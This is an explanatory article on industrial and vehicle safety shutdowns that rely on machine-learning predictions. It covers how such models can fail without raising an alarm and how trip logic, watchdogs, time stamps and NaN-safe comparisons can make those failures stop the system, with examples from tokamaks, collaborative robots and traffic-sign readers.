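# Safe shutdown that depends on an AI model's predictions: fail-safe design and silent model failure

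## What is a shutdown that depends on a model's prediction?

A safety shutdown automatically brings a machine or an industrial process to a harmless condition when danger arises. Usually, a sensor measures a physical quantity, such as pressure, and the equipment stops when the reading passes a fixed limit. A shutdown that depends on a model's prediction adds a machine-learning model between the sensor and the decision to stop. This program learns from example data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It uses measurements or images to estimate, for instance, the probability that the process is about to go wrong, and that estimate determines whether the equipment stops.

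In *AI and Functional safety* (2024), process safety specialists Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig predicted that AI would be used inside a safety function in their field only "in rare cases". Research groups working on fusion experiments and factory robots have let a model trigger the stop.

### From sensor to valve

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) illustrates a conventional shutdown with a pressurized tank. A pressure transmitter sends its reading to a logic solver, the controller that runs the safety logic. The logic solver compares the reading with a "high high" limit, which lies above the "high" limit that only sounds an alarm for the operators. When the pressure passes the high high limit, the logic solver signals a small solenoid-operated valve to switch position, and the main shutdown valve closes.

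The automatic command is called a trip. It leads to the safe state, in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. A demand is an occasion when the process actually needs the trip. Demands can be rare. The functional-safety standards that Lundteigen summarises class a function as "low-demand" if it faces no more than one demand a year on average. They also grade safety functions by how reliable they must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 up to SIL 4.

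The hardware in this chain is fail-safe, meaning that a fault in it leads to the safe state. The trip command is often an "off" signal, so a cut cable has the same effect as a trip. A spring closes the shutdown valve if the power fails. A transmitter that detects an internal fault can force its output outside the measuring range to mark the reading as unreliable. The plant loses some production with this design, because these faults stop it even when nothing is wrong with the process.

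Now suppose the designers add a model. It takes in the last few minutes of pressure, temperature and feed flow, and puts out a score: the estimated probability that the pressure will pass the vessel's limit within the next five minutes. A simple rule compares the score with a threshold, say 0.7, and issues the trip when the score is higher. The solenoid and the shutdown valve stay as they were. Written out, with H for the length of time ahead and θ for the threshold:

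p(t) = P(dangerous event between t and t + H, given the measurements up to t)

trip if p(t) > θ

*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) distinguishes the predictor, which computes a score, from the alarm policy, which acts on that score. The paper evaluates the two separately because alarms can perform poorly if the score ranks situations badly or if the threshold is set wrong.

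EXL-50U, a tokamak in China, has a working shutdown system that depends on a model's prediction. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a very hot plasma in a magnetic field. Sometimes the plasma loses its confinement within milliseconds, which is called a disruption, and releases its heat and electromagnetic force onto the machine's walls. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes in eight signals, including plasma current, density, radiation and position, and outputs a probability of disruption every millisecond. If the probability exceeds a preset threshold, the central control system commands a fast valve to inject gas, which cools the plasma and ends the discharge less violently. The path from signal to command took under a millisecond in nearly every sample measured,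 and the valve opens fully within another half a millisecond.

### What the model can be asked to do

The EXL-50U network predicts a dangerous event before it happens. A model in this role has to be right early enough for the response to work, and how early that is depends on the response. Koshizuka and Yaguchi point out that gas injection needs only a short lead time, whereas ramping the plasma down in a controlled way needs much more.

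A model can also recognise a dangerous condition that exists now. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line for a little over five hours with no fence around it. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scanned the workspace, and a neural network used the scan to estimate where there were obstacles. The robot slowed down when an object was in an outer zone and made a protective stop when one was in the inner zone. This kind of shutdown requires no forecast, though the robot still needs time to stop before it touches anyone.

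The remaining option is a residual trigger, in which the model learns what normal operation looks like and predicts what a sensor should read. The residual is the gap between the measurement y and the prediction ŷ, r = |y − ŷ|, and the system trips if r exceeds a limit δ. Suppose the model of the pressure tank predicts 6.0 bar from the current feed flow and temperature, the gauge reads 7.5 bar, and δ is 1 bar. The residual is 1.5 bar, so the system trips even though the pressure is well below the high-high limit of 10 bar.

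This approach is attractive because designers need plenty of data from normal running but no records of accidents. However, a residual measures how unexpected a reading is, not how dangerous it is. A harmless new production recipe can produce a large residual, while a real fault can produce a small one if the prediction drifts along with the measurement.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the model's role, there are four possible outcomes, because the model may or may not trigger a trip and the danger may or may not be real. The counts in the table come from Zhou and colleagues' online test of their system on 160 discharges.

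| | Alarm in time | No alarm, or an alarm too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Real danger (a demand)** | Correct trip: 42 | Missed trip: 9 |
| **No danger** | Spurious trip: 18 | Correctly left running: 91 |

The system detected 42 of 51 disruptions (82.4%) and raised a false alarm on 18 of 109 harmless discharges (16.5%). These figures cover only the warnings, and the evidence that the gas works comes from a separate test of the valve.

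In an earlier trial, the researchers shuffled discharges from different periods together before splitting them into training and test sets. The same type of model then had a detection rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. On later discharges, the detection rate was almost the same, but the false-alarm rate was more than twice as high. Zhou and colleagues warn that shuffling makes results look better because the test data then resemble the training data.

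Two of the boundaries in the table are less definite than they look. The one between a correct trip and a missed trip depends on how early a warning must come. Zhou and colleagues count a disruption as caught only if the warning came at least 15 milliseconds ahead, the time their mitigation system needs. Koshizuka and Yaguchi use a deadline of 40 milliseconds. The same warning, 20 milliseconds ahead, would therefore be a correct trip under the first rule and a missed trip under the second.

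The line between a spurious trip and a justified one is also unclear. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025), a study of a large European tokamak, reports that false alarms tended to coincide with plasma instabilities that experts had labelled as precursors of disruption. In these cases, the plasma was unstable but then recovered. Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on what the operators want the alarm for.

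Older safety vocabulary treats a spurious trip as the harmless error. The process-industry standard IEC 61511-1, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reproduces, gives "spurious trip failure" as another name for a "safe failure" and reserves "dangerous failure" for faults that can leave the safety system unable to act. This classification suits a tank with a valve better than it suits an airbag. In Lundteigen's airbag example, the safe state is "released", yet a release in normal driving can make the driver lose control.

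Stopping is not always the safe state. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport, a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and some chemical processes have to run until a reaction is complete. These systems need a fail-operational design, which keeps the essential function running after a fault.

### Why use a model at all?

A fixed limit on a measured quantity is useful partly because it is easy to check. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the usual alternative to a neural network in a robot cell, in which a laser scanner measures the distance d to the nearest person and the robot's speed depends only on d. The robot moves at its nominal speed beyond an outer boundary d₁ and stops at an inner boundary d₀. Between the two, its speed rises linearly with distance, as a fraction (d − d₀)/(d₁ −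 d₀) of nominal, and an inspector can check this with a tape measure.

The textbook chapter *Safety* makes a related point with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a gas tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve that lets gas out improves safety more, even with thinner walls. The chapter applies this to machine learning. Better accuracy makes errors rarer but doesn't reduce the harm each one causes, so designers should treat every model as an unreliable component and build protection around it.

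Some hazards, however, have no single measurable limit. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, gives the example of a robot arm that should stop for a person but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes, since a collision between the two machines would hurt nobody. A distance reading can't distinguish the two cases. Nobody can write an exact specification of a person either ("what defines a human?", in the paper's words), so the training data have to serve as the specification.

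*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from driving. An emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal is not enough to distinguish the two.

In the robot cell, stopping for everything would be perfectly safe but slow, so the model increases production while adding a way to fail that the laser scanner does not have. A car, by contrast, would hardly be usable if it stopped for every object, and Ferreira and colleagues consider machine learning the only way to detect pedestrians in camera images in such uncontrolled surroundings.

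Other hazards must be predicted, because by the time a sensor can measure them it is too late to act. Disruptions are the extreme case. The sudden loss of heat typically takes about a millisecond, while in the valve test on EXL-50U the injected gas took roughly five milliseconds to take effect, so a trip that waited for the disruption itself would come too late. Early protection systems on other tokamaks used fixed thresholds on precursors such as radiation levels and plasma density. Fixed thresholds were difficult to use because disruptions have several causes, and according to Koshizuka and Yaguchi, some give signs tens of milliseconds ahead and others hundreds.

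Hydrogen leaks develop more slowly. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) study ship refuelling. A conventional emergency shutdown there acts once the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, 4% in air. Sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation could forecast the build-up but takes hours. Their model estimates the leak rate from early readings and forecasts within seconds how the cloud will spread, which gives operators a chance to act before the shutdown starts.

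The model plays no part in the emergency shutdown, however, which keeps its fixed limit and its own conventional logic. If the forecast is wrong, the operators may lose their early warning or act needlessly, but the emergency shutdown still works as the last barrier. This seems clearly the better arrangement where a fixed limit can act in time, but in the hard cases, such as the tokamak, a fixed limit would act too late.

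### What "no alarm" means

Most of the systems described so far use trip-on-alarm logic, in which the equipment runs unless the model reports danger. Run-permission logic instead stops the equipment unless the model keeps giving fresh, valid evidence of safety. Under trip-on-alarm logic, a low score keeps the equipment running whether there is no danger or there is a danger the model cannot recognise. Ferreira and colleagues mention an image model that had learned a fixed set of object categories from street scenes, with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model still produces an answer, although none of its possible answers is correct, and neural networks can attach high confidence to wrong answers.

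A model fails silently when it loses its ability to detect danger without producing an error or alarm. The fail-safe hardware does not protect against this. The spring in the shutdown valve responds to a loss of power, and the logic solver can reject a transmitter reading outside the valid range. Neither safeguard is triggered when a model that has stopped detecting danger sends a valid score, such as 0.02, on time over a working cable.

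Ordinary sensors can fail silently too. A pressure gauge can stick at 6 bar, and IEC 61511-1 provides for proof tests to reveal faults that the equipment's own diagnostics miss. A technician can test the gauge by applying a known pressure and seeing whether it responds. But an equivalent test for a model would have to cover the kinds of danger that might occur, including those nobody thought to put in the training data.

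How much operators can learn from the absence of a warning depends on how often danger occurs. In the EXL-50U test, 51 of the 160 discharges disrupted, about 32%. Of the 100 discharges for which the system gave no timely warning, 9 disrupted, so the absence of a warning indicated a lower risk, but not a negligible one. In a plant that faces a demand for shutdown once in ten years on average, a model that had lost all ability to recognise danger would give no warnings, yet it would have about a 90% chance of making no errors in any one year.

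## How can the model fail without raising an alarm?

Ordinary software raises an error when its execution fails, for instance when it divides by zero or follows an invalid pointer. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) separates such faults from "insufficiencies", weaknesses in what a model has learned. An insufficiency has no effect until a particular input triggers it. The model then computes a wrong output, but the software raises no error because every instruction ran correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous if no later step compensates for it.

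Other silent failures begin outside the model, in the software that supplies its inputs or uses its score.

### Old data in place of new

Suppose the gauge on the pressure tank sends a reading every second, and its network link drops just after it sends a reading of 6.0 bar. A model usually needs a complete set of inputs, so programmers often fill gaps with the last value received, a method called forward filling. This works well for a gap of a second or two. But if the link stays down for an hour, the model receives 6.0 bar 3,600 times and keeps putting out a score of 0.02 while the real pressure climbs. The operator sees a flat trend and a low score, as they would if the pressure were steady. No error appears because 6.0 bar is a valid reading and the input is complete. The age of the reading would reveal the problem, but forward filling hides it unless the programmer also passes on the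 original time stamp.

Forward filling can even undo a hardware protection, the out-of-range signal that a faulty transmitter sends. If the software treats out-of-range values as missing and fills them in, it replaces the fault signal with the last normal reading. Leaving an invalid number in the gap isn't safe either, because comparing it with the threshold may never return true.

The score can also freeze. The program that runs the model may hang while the trip logic keeps reading the last score from memory. Or a fault in data preparation may set every input to zero, so the model runs normally but computes the same score each time. In both cases, a check that the computer is on and sending messages would find nothing wrong.

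A model stuck on one output is harder to notice when its output normally varies little. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a model that helps a Renault inspector judge photographs of rear-axle welds. Almost all the welds are sound, so a model stuck on "compliant" would nearly always be right. Kaakai and Raffi point out that the rarity of bad welds already tends to make the inspector less attentive.

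### Confident errors

A classifier with a fixed set of categories assigns one of them even to an unfamiliar input, as with the dog in the street scene. Its confidence score reflects how far that category outscores the others. Burton lists a match between confidence and accuracy among the properties a safe model may need, meaning that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Engineers can check this on test data, but it may not hold for inputs unlike that data.

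The Renault model performs very well within a range of image brightness, but its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, drops sharply outside that range. If a lamp above the production line slowly dims, the photographs still arrive and the model still labels every weld, so the inspector sees results coming in as usual.

US regulators are investigating a related problem in cars. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), includes software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suspects that this software fails to detect a degraded state when visibility is poor, and lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to the news site Electrek, NHTSA says that in the crashes it has examined so far, the software missed ordinary road conditions that were obscuring the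 cameras' view. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still calls this a "potential failure", and the investigation was open at that time. If the suspicion is right, the driving model performed worse and the software meant to report this gave no warning, so both failed silently.

The international standard ISO 7240-7, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Fire Detection and Alarm Systems* (2024) reproduces, requires an "open" smoke detector, one with no enclosed sensing chamber, to signal a fault if something completely covers its surface. A laboratory can test this with black paper. Glare and fog are harder cases than a complete covering because they reduce what a camera can see by degrees.

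Models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Kaakai and Raffi wrote in 2023 that machine-learning models rarely exceeded 99% accuracy. At that accuracy, a model processing ten camera images a second makes an error every ten seconds on average. The two argue that a single error rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, and that persistent errors are more dangerous. Successive images show almost the same scene, so whatever caused one error will probably cause the next. Three errors in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the one in a million expected if errors were independent. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss these errors because the inputs can be ordinary.

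### A misread sign and a "fully safe" report

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the rest of a safety system relies on a model's wrong answer. The researchers simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at a short distance. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs. They trained it on 80% of a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes.

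The sign reader's output goes into a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. It combines the speed limit with the vehicle's own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. The network gives a probability for each of six states. In the best state, "fully safe", the vehicle carries on normally. In "critical ML failure", it falls back to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

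The researchers first ran the assessment with no check on the sign reader. Whenever the vehicle's speed was at or below the limit the model had read, "fully safe" was the most likely state, with a probability of 42%. Nothing in the calculation could reflect a misreading, so a wrong limit gave the same 42% as a correct one. The paper counts three of its six cases as misread signs, and two of these ended as "fully safe". For one of the two, the table lists a limit of 30 km/h and a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h. In the third misread case, the vehicle was faster than even the misread limit, so the system reported an elevated risk.

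These counts are less certain than the logic behind them, because the paper's table and text disagree in places. For example, the table lists one supposedly misread case as a 60 km/h sign with a 60 km/h limit. The "fully safe" verdict was also weak, since the same calculation gave a combined probability of 28% to "elevated risk" and "high risk". A vehicle that acts only on the most likely state ignores this risk.

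For the second run, Arshadizadeh and colleagues added a reliability check called SafeML. It compares the colours of each image with those of the training images for the predicted sign, because the true sign is unknown during a drive. SafeML uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. A resampling test then estimates the probability that a distance that large would arise by chance. If that probability is 1% or less for any of the three colour channels, SafeML marks the reading as unreliable, and the Bayesian network takes this into account.

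The check flagged eight of the ten cases in this run. "Critical ML failure" became the most likely state in all eight, with a probability of 54% if the vehicle was within the limit it had read and 42% if it was not. In one case, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h passed a 30 km/h sign, which the model read as 60. The check moved the vehicle to the fallback, although its speed and distance gave no cause for concern. Without the check, a speed of 40 would have counted as within the limit and the report would have been "fully safe".

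Two of the eight flags were false alarms, raised on 80 km/h signs that the model had read correctly. The paper calls the resulting fallback "non-disruptive", but it did not measure how a platoon behaves if one vehicle keeps changing mode. In the two cases without a flag, the outcome depended on the sign reader alone, as before, and one outcome was "fully safe". The paper's text describes both cases as misreadings, but its table lists them as correct. The conclusion accepts that the check sometimes misses errors.

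The test images were also a mild challenge because they came from the same collection as the training images. The researchers treated the ones the model misread as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. Ten selected cases can't show how often the check would miss an error or raise a false alarm on the road, but the study does show that a flag can override an otherwise reassuring assessment.

### Scores that no longer reach the threshold

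A model can keep its ability to recognise danger and still stop causing trips. This can happen after an update. Suppose the old model learned from equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, and the threshold is 0.7. Engineers then retrain it on data with nine harmless examples for every dangerous one, which is closer to real operation. If both models have learned their data perfectly, the same evidence now produces odds of danger nine times lower:

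old score 0.95 → odds 19 to 1

new odds 19/9 ≈ 2.1 to 1 → new score 0.68

The new model ranks situations exactly as well as the old one, and its probabilities are more realistic. But an event that the old model scored at 0.95 no longer causes a trip, because reaching the 0.7 threshold now takes evidence that the old model would have scored above 0.954. The operator sees fewer alarms after the update and may take this for an improvement. The software reports no error because the file loaded correctly and every score lies between 0 and 1.

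Smoothing can have a similar effect. Because models make isolated errors, designers often average the score over several steps so that one bad value can't stop the plant. If the normal score is 0.02 and a dangerous event scores 0.99 for five steps, a 20-step average peaks at 0.26, far below the trip threshold of 0.7. The operator sees at most a small bump in the curve. The event would have to last 15 steps to cause a trip.

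Even when the event lasts long enough, smoothing delays the trip. On the EXL-50U tokamak, a warning must come 15 milliseconds before a disruption. If someone added this 20-step average to the tokamak's millisecond scores, and the model detected the first signs of a disruption 25 milliseconds ahead, the gas valve would be triggered too late, with only about 10 milliseconds left.

### An anomaly model that reproduces the anomaly

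An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it on normal data and use the rebuilding error as a residual trigger covering many measurements at once. They assume the network will rebuild abnormal data poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely.

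In a tank with two sensors, the normal pressure in bar is always a tenth of the temperature in degrees Celsius, such as 5 bar at 50 °C or 7 bar at 70 °C. A linear autoencoder that compresses the two readings into one number learns this ratio, which is all it needs to reconstruct normal data. If both readings rise uncontrollably to 15 bar at 150 °C, the ratio still holds. The residual, which is the difference between the readings and their reconstruction, is therefore zero, and an alarm based on it stays off. A harmless 6 bar at 65 °C breaks the ratio and produces a nonzero residual. Bouman and Heskes prove the general result that, at any distance from the normal data, there are inputs a linear autoencoder reproduces without error.

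The proof doesn't carry over to every non-linear network, so Bouman and Heskes ran experiments. Small networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, often behaved like linear ones outside their training data. Bouman and Heskes also trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for inputs that it rebuilt too well. They found an artificial image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014. The lowest error on any normal training image was 8.47, so a threshold low enough to catch the artificial image would have rejected every normal training image.

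That image was found by a deliberate search, but natural inputs can also go undetected. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, used the same three digits and explain how an ordinary handwritten 1 can pass as normal. An autoencoder that has learned several kinds of normal data may also reproduce combinations of their features, and a 1 can be one such combination of 4, 5 and 7. In a plant, the equivalent might be a state halfway between idling and full load that never occurs in healthy operation.

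In all these cases, the operator sees a small residual, which the system was built to show as a sign of health. Good results on normal data don't rule out the problem. In the experiments by Bouman and Heskes, whether it appeared depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values, and sometimes it disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. They advise users to search for such inputs before relying on an autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues propose a training method that pushes the rebuilt version away from artificially disturbed inputs, but their mathematical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the disturbances used in training.

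### A prediction that follows the fault

The autoencoder stays the same after training, but many residual triggers use a prediction that keeps adjusting to recent measurements. Sensors age, filters clog and the weather changes, so a fixed prediction would cause more and more spurious trips. This adjustment can keep the trigger from detecting a slow fault.

The simplest adaptive prediction is a running average. At every step, the prediction ŷ moves a fraction a of the way towards the latest measurement y:

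ŷ(next) = ŷ + a(y − ŷ)

Call the gap e = y − ŷ, and let a fault raise the measurement by r per step, so that y(next) = y + r. The next gap is then

e(next) = y(next) − ŷ(next)

= y + r − ŷ − a(y − ŷ)

= (1 − a)e + r

At each step, the fault adds r to the gap and the adjustment removes ae. The gap grows until these two amounts are equal, which happens at e = r/a. If the gap starts at zero, its size after n steps is

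e(n) = (r/a)(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

For example, a bearing normally runs at 60 °C, and its temperature is read once a minute. The update rate a is 0.01, the temperature drifts up by r = 0.02 °C a minute, and the machine trips if the gap exceeds 3 °C. The gap settles at 0.02/0.01 = 2 °C, so the machine never trips.

| Minutes | Measured (°C) | Running average (°C) | Gap to running average (°C) | Gap to a fixed 60 °C (°C) |
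|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 62.0 | 60.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,500 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |

An operator whose screen shows only the gap sees it level off safely below the limit while the bearing overheats. No error appears, because the running average is working as designed.

This trigger responds to a steady drift only if r is greater than the threshold multiplied by a, here 0.03 °C a minute. A drift of 0.04 °C a minute causes a trip after 138 minutes, but a drift of 0.03 or less can continue forever without causing one. If the prediction adjusts faster, even faster drifts can go undetected. With a = 1, the prediction is the previous reading, and the gap in the example is only 0.02 °C. Retraining can have the same effect over a longer period, since a neural network that engineers retrain every month on the previous month's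 data may learn to treat a slow fault as normal.

A fixed reference makes slow drift detectable. If the prediction stays at 60 °C, the gap grows by 0.02 °C per minute and reaches the 3 °C threshold after 150 minutes, when the bearing is at 63 °C. However, a fixed reference causes more spurious trips, because a hot summer that harmlessly warms the bearing by 4 °C would also stop the machine. An absolute limit of 90 °C doesn't depend on the prediction, but it acts much later, after 1,500 minutes (25 hours). Combining an adaptive residual with an absolute limit seems sensible, because the residual detects sudden jumps early and the limit detects changes that the residual has adapted to.

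Smoke detectors have faced this problem for years. Dust in the sensing chamber raises the signal in clean air, so manufacturers build in drift compensation, which raises the alarm threshold to match. ISO 7240-7 notes that this makes the detector less sensitive to a slow increase in real smoke, and it limits the resulting delay. If the smoke signal rises by more than a quarter of the original threshold per hour, a compensated detector must sound the alarm within 1.6 times the uncompensated time, plus 100 seconds. For a fire that an uncompensated detector would report after four hours, the limit is about 6.4 hours. Across this range of fires, the total compensation must also stay below 0.6 of the original threshold.

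The standard doesn't require detectors to respond to slower fires. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda examined the same rule in the European standards and conclude that a fire that takes five hours to develop "can remain undetected indefinitely". They add that a detector exposed to forest fire smoke for a day could adapt to it and stay insensitive after the air clears, because the standards don't require the compensation to come down again. Both work for Xtralis, whose own detectors avoid drift compensation, so they have a commercial interest in these conclusions. But the running average shows that a slow fire can go undetected wherever compensation is unlimited and can keep up with the smoke.

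Capping how far the running average can move in total would solve this. If the bearing's average can never move more than 5 °C from the original 60 °C, the system trips once the temperature passes 68 °C, however slow the drift. At 0.02 °C a minute, that takes 400 minutes. The trigger can still adjust to summer heat within the cap.

### Manipulated inputs

An attacker who can alter measurements on their way to the model can exploit the same weaknesses to hide a dangerous condition. The altered values can imitate normal operation, or stay among the abnormal inputs that the model scores as normal. Bouman and Heskes mention that attackers could target the regions where an autoencoder reproduces anomalies. The altered values are valid and arrive on time, so no error appears, and if the operator's screen uses the same data, it shows normal operation too.

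Past error rates are a poor guide to the risk of an attack, because an attacker may be able to choose an input that would occur by chance only once in a million readings. Training the model to be more accurate on ordinary data therefore offers limited protection. An absolute limit on a separate sensor, with its own wiring to the shutdown valve, still works when someone has falsified the model's inputs.

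## How should the shutdown be wired so that a silent model stops the system?

Engineers protect a shutdown against cut cables and power failures with a principle called de-energise-to-trip. Power or a signal keeps the system running, and losing it stops the system. Train air brakes apply the same principle with air pressure. A pressurised pipe along the carriages keeps the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. The spring-closed shutdown valve on the pressure tank also follows the principle. An airbag, by contrast, needs a current to fire, so a cut wire would leave the driver unprotected.

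A steady "on" signal is vulnerable to a faulty transistor, which can stick on and keep the system running even when the logic signals a shutdown. Some designers therefore use a signal that alternates between on and off, with a circuit that holds a relay closed only while the signal is changing. If the output sticks at either value, the relay opens and the system stops.

### Silence as a reason to stop

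A model's score can serve as that changing signal, but only under run-permission logic. Each low score allows the system to run for a short time, and the system stops if that permission expires before a new one arrives. Under trip-on-alarm logic, the model can stop the system only by sending an alarm, so a silent model can't stop it.

The table shows how both kinds of logic respond to five faults during a real danger, with a trip threshold of 0.7.

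| Fault | What reaches the trip logic | Trip-on-alarm | Run-permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model program crashes | No new score | Keeps running | Stops when the last permission expires |
| Output is late | A high score, after a delay | Keeps running until the score arrives, perhaps too late | Stops when the last permission expires |
| Output freezes | The same 0.02, again and again | Keeps running | Stops if the logic checks the age of the data, otherwise keeps running |
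| Output is an invalid number | A value that is not a number | Keeps running | Stops |
| Model is confidently wrong | A fresh, valid 0.02 | Keeps running | Keeps running |

Run-permission logic handles the first four faults better but causes more spurious trips. If the computer that runs the tank's model restarts for a minute once a week, and each permission lasts five seconds, the plant stops 52 times a year with nothing wrong in the tank. Operators may then be tempted to bypass the model. The design also assumes that stopping is safe. Where it isn't, the loss of permission has to start a fallback instead.

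### A score that is not a number

Nearly all computers follow IEEE 754, an arithmetic standard that includes a value called NaN ("not a number") for results that have no meaning, such as zero divided by zero.

A stuck gauge can produce a NaN ("not a number"). Programmers often standardise a reading before the model receives it, by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent standard deviation, which measures how much the readings vary. If the tank's gauge sticks at exactly 6.0 bar for the whole averaging period, the calculation becomes (6.0 − 6.0)/0, which gives NaN. Adding to a NaN or multiplying it gives another NaN, so the model's score normally becomes NaN too.

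Any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. This has opposite effects on the two kinds of logic:

trip if score > 0.7: the comparison is false, so there is no trip

run only if score < 0.7: the comparison is false, so the system stops

For ordinary numbers, the two rules differ only at exactly 0.7, so a test with ordinary numbers would probably not reveal the difference. "Run unless score > 0.7" looks like run-permission logic, but the comparison is false for a NaN, so the system keeps running. The safe form is a condition that only a valid, low score can make true.

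Other code can undo this protection before the comparison. Programmers often force a score into the range from 0 to 1 by taking the larger of the score and 0, then the smaller of that result and 1. In C, the standard function for the larger of two numbers ignores an invalid number (NaN) and returns the other one. An invalid score therefore becomes 0, the safest value on the scale, and even run-permission logic allows the system to run. The check for invalid numbers has to come before the score is forced into range.

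A single NaN can also have a lasting effect in the bearing example, because the running average computes each new value from the previous one. Once the average becomes NaN, it stays NaN until someone resets it. Until then, a trip-on-alarm rule that uses the average would not trip, even if the gauge failed for only a second.

### Checking that the permission is fresh and valid

A watchdog timer is the usual protection against a crashed or hanging program. It is a separate countdown that the program must restart at regular intervals. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer cuts the run signal. The timer needs its own clock, because a fault in a shared clock could stop both the program and the countdown.

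The restart command belongs at the end of the complete calculation. If a small background routine sends it instead, that routine can keep the watchdog from tripping for hours after the model has hung. Some watchdogs also trip when the command comes too early, which detects a program stuck in a short loop.

The time allowed depends on how fast the danger can develop. Suppose the tank's pressure can climb from normal to the vessel's limit in 60 seconds and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. If the model crashes just as the pressure starts to rise, the permission has to expire within 50 seconds of the last good score. A sensible designer would choose a much shorter time because other parts of the system also cause delays.

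A watchdog can confirm that the program is running, but the program may still be working with old data. The remedy is to time-stamp each measurement when the sensor takes it and to pass the oldest stamp on with the score. In the earlier example of the broken network link, a five-second limit on data age would have ended the permission five seconds after the last real reading. The logic should also reject time stamps from the future, because a wrong clock can give old data a negative age, which would pass a "less than five seconds" test.

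Range checks deal with values that are current but impossible. Flehmig and colleagues put an "input guard" in front of their hydrogen model to check the format, range and integrity of the incoming data. On the tank, such a guard would catch the data-preparation fault that sets every input to zero, provided that zero lies outside the range the plant can produce. Many industrial sensors make this easier by sending 4 milliamps for the lowest reading and 20 for the highest. A broken wire gives 0 milliamps, which the guard can't confuse with a low pressure. The score needs a lower bound too, since a faulty score of −5 is less than 0.7. With all these checks in place, the rule for the tank becomes:

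run only if 0 ≤ score < 0.7, and 0 ≤ age of oldest input < 5 s, and all inputs are in range

Designers can add a third output, "unknown", to the model's "safe" and "dangerous". The input guard or a separate monitor sets it when it rejects the data. Run-permission logic treats "unknown" as a missing permission, while trip-on-alarm logic ignores it unless designers add a special rule.

Stopping at every "unknown" may be impractical. If the model produces a score every second and the guard wrongly rejects one in a thousand, the plant would trip about 86 times a day. If the logic instead waited for three rejections in a row, and errors were independent, a spurious trip would occur about once in 32 years, but the system would react two seconds later to a real fault. Successive errors are rarely independent, so the true rate would be higher, and only a trial on the plant could measure it.

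After a trip, the logic should latch, meaning that it stays tripped even if the score falls again. Stopping the feed lowers the pressure, which lowers the score, so without a latch the valve would reopen and the pressure would climb. The plant could repeat this cycle with the original fault still present. A latch also prevents a model that has crashed and restarted from reopening the valve before it has collected enough measurements for a sound prediction. A person has to find the cause and reset the system by hand. The reset should only allow a start, with a separate command to begin operation, so that a jammed reset button can't restart the plant.

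### When a fresh score is wrong

None of these checks help if the model runs normally but wrongly predicts that conditions are safe. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes that in conventional systems, the loss of a function is usually easier to detect than a wrong output, and expects the same of systems with machine learning. The paper considers combining a monitor with a backup, because a learned component has only a limited ability to detect its own failures.

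The best-known collection of designs for this problem is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known by its number, TR 5469. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented three architectural patterns from its draft:

- **Backup:** a simpler function without AI takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. It may perform less well than the model, and it can be as basic as doing nothing, where that is safe.
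- **Supervision:** a supervisor function with fixed constraints restricts the learned component to a safe subset of its possible actions.
- **Redundancy:** several learned components work in parallel, and a voter or aggregator combines their outputs. The draft turns to this pattern when neither a backup nor safe limits are available.

Flehmig and colleagues give the same three patterns from the published version and add that designers can combine them.

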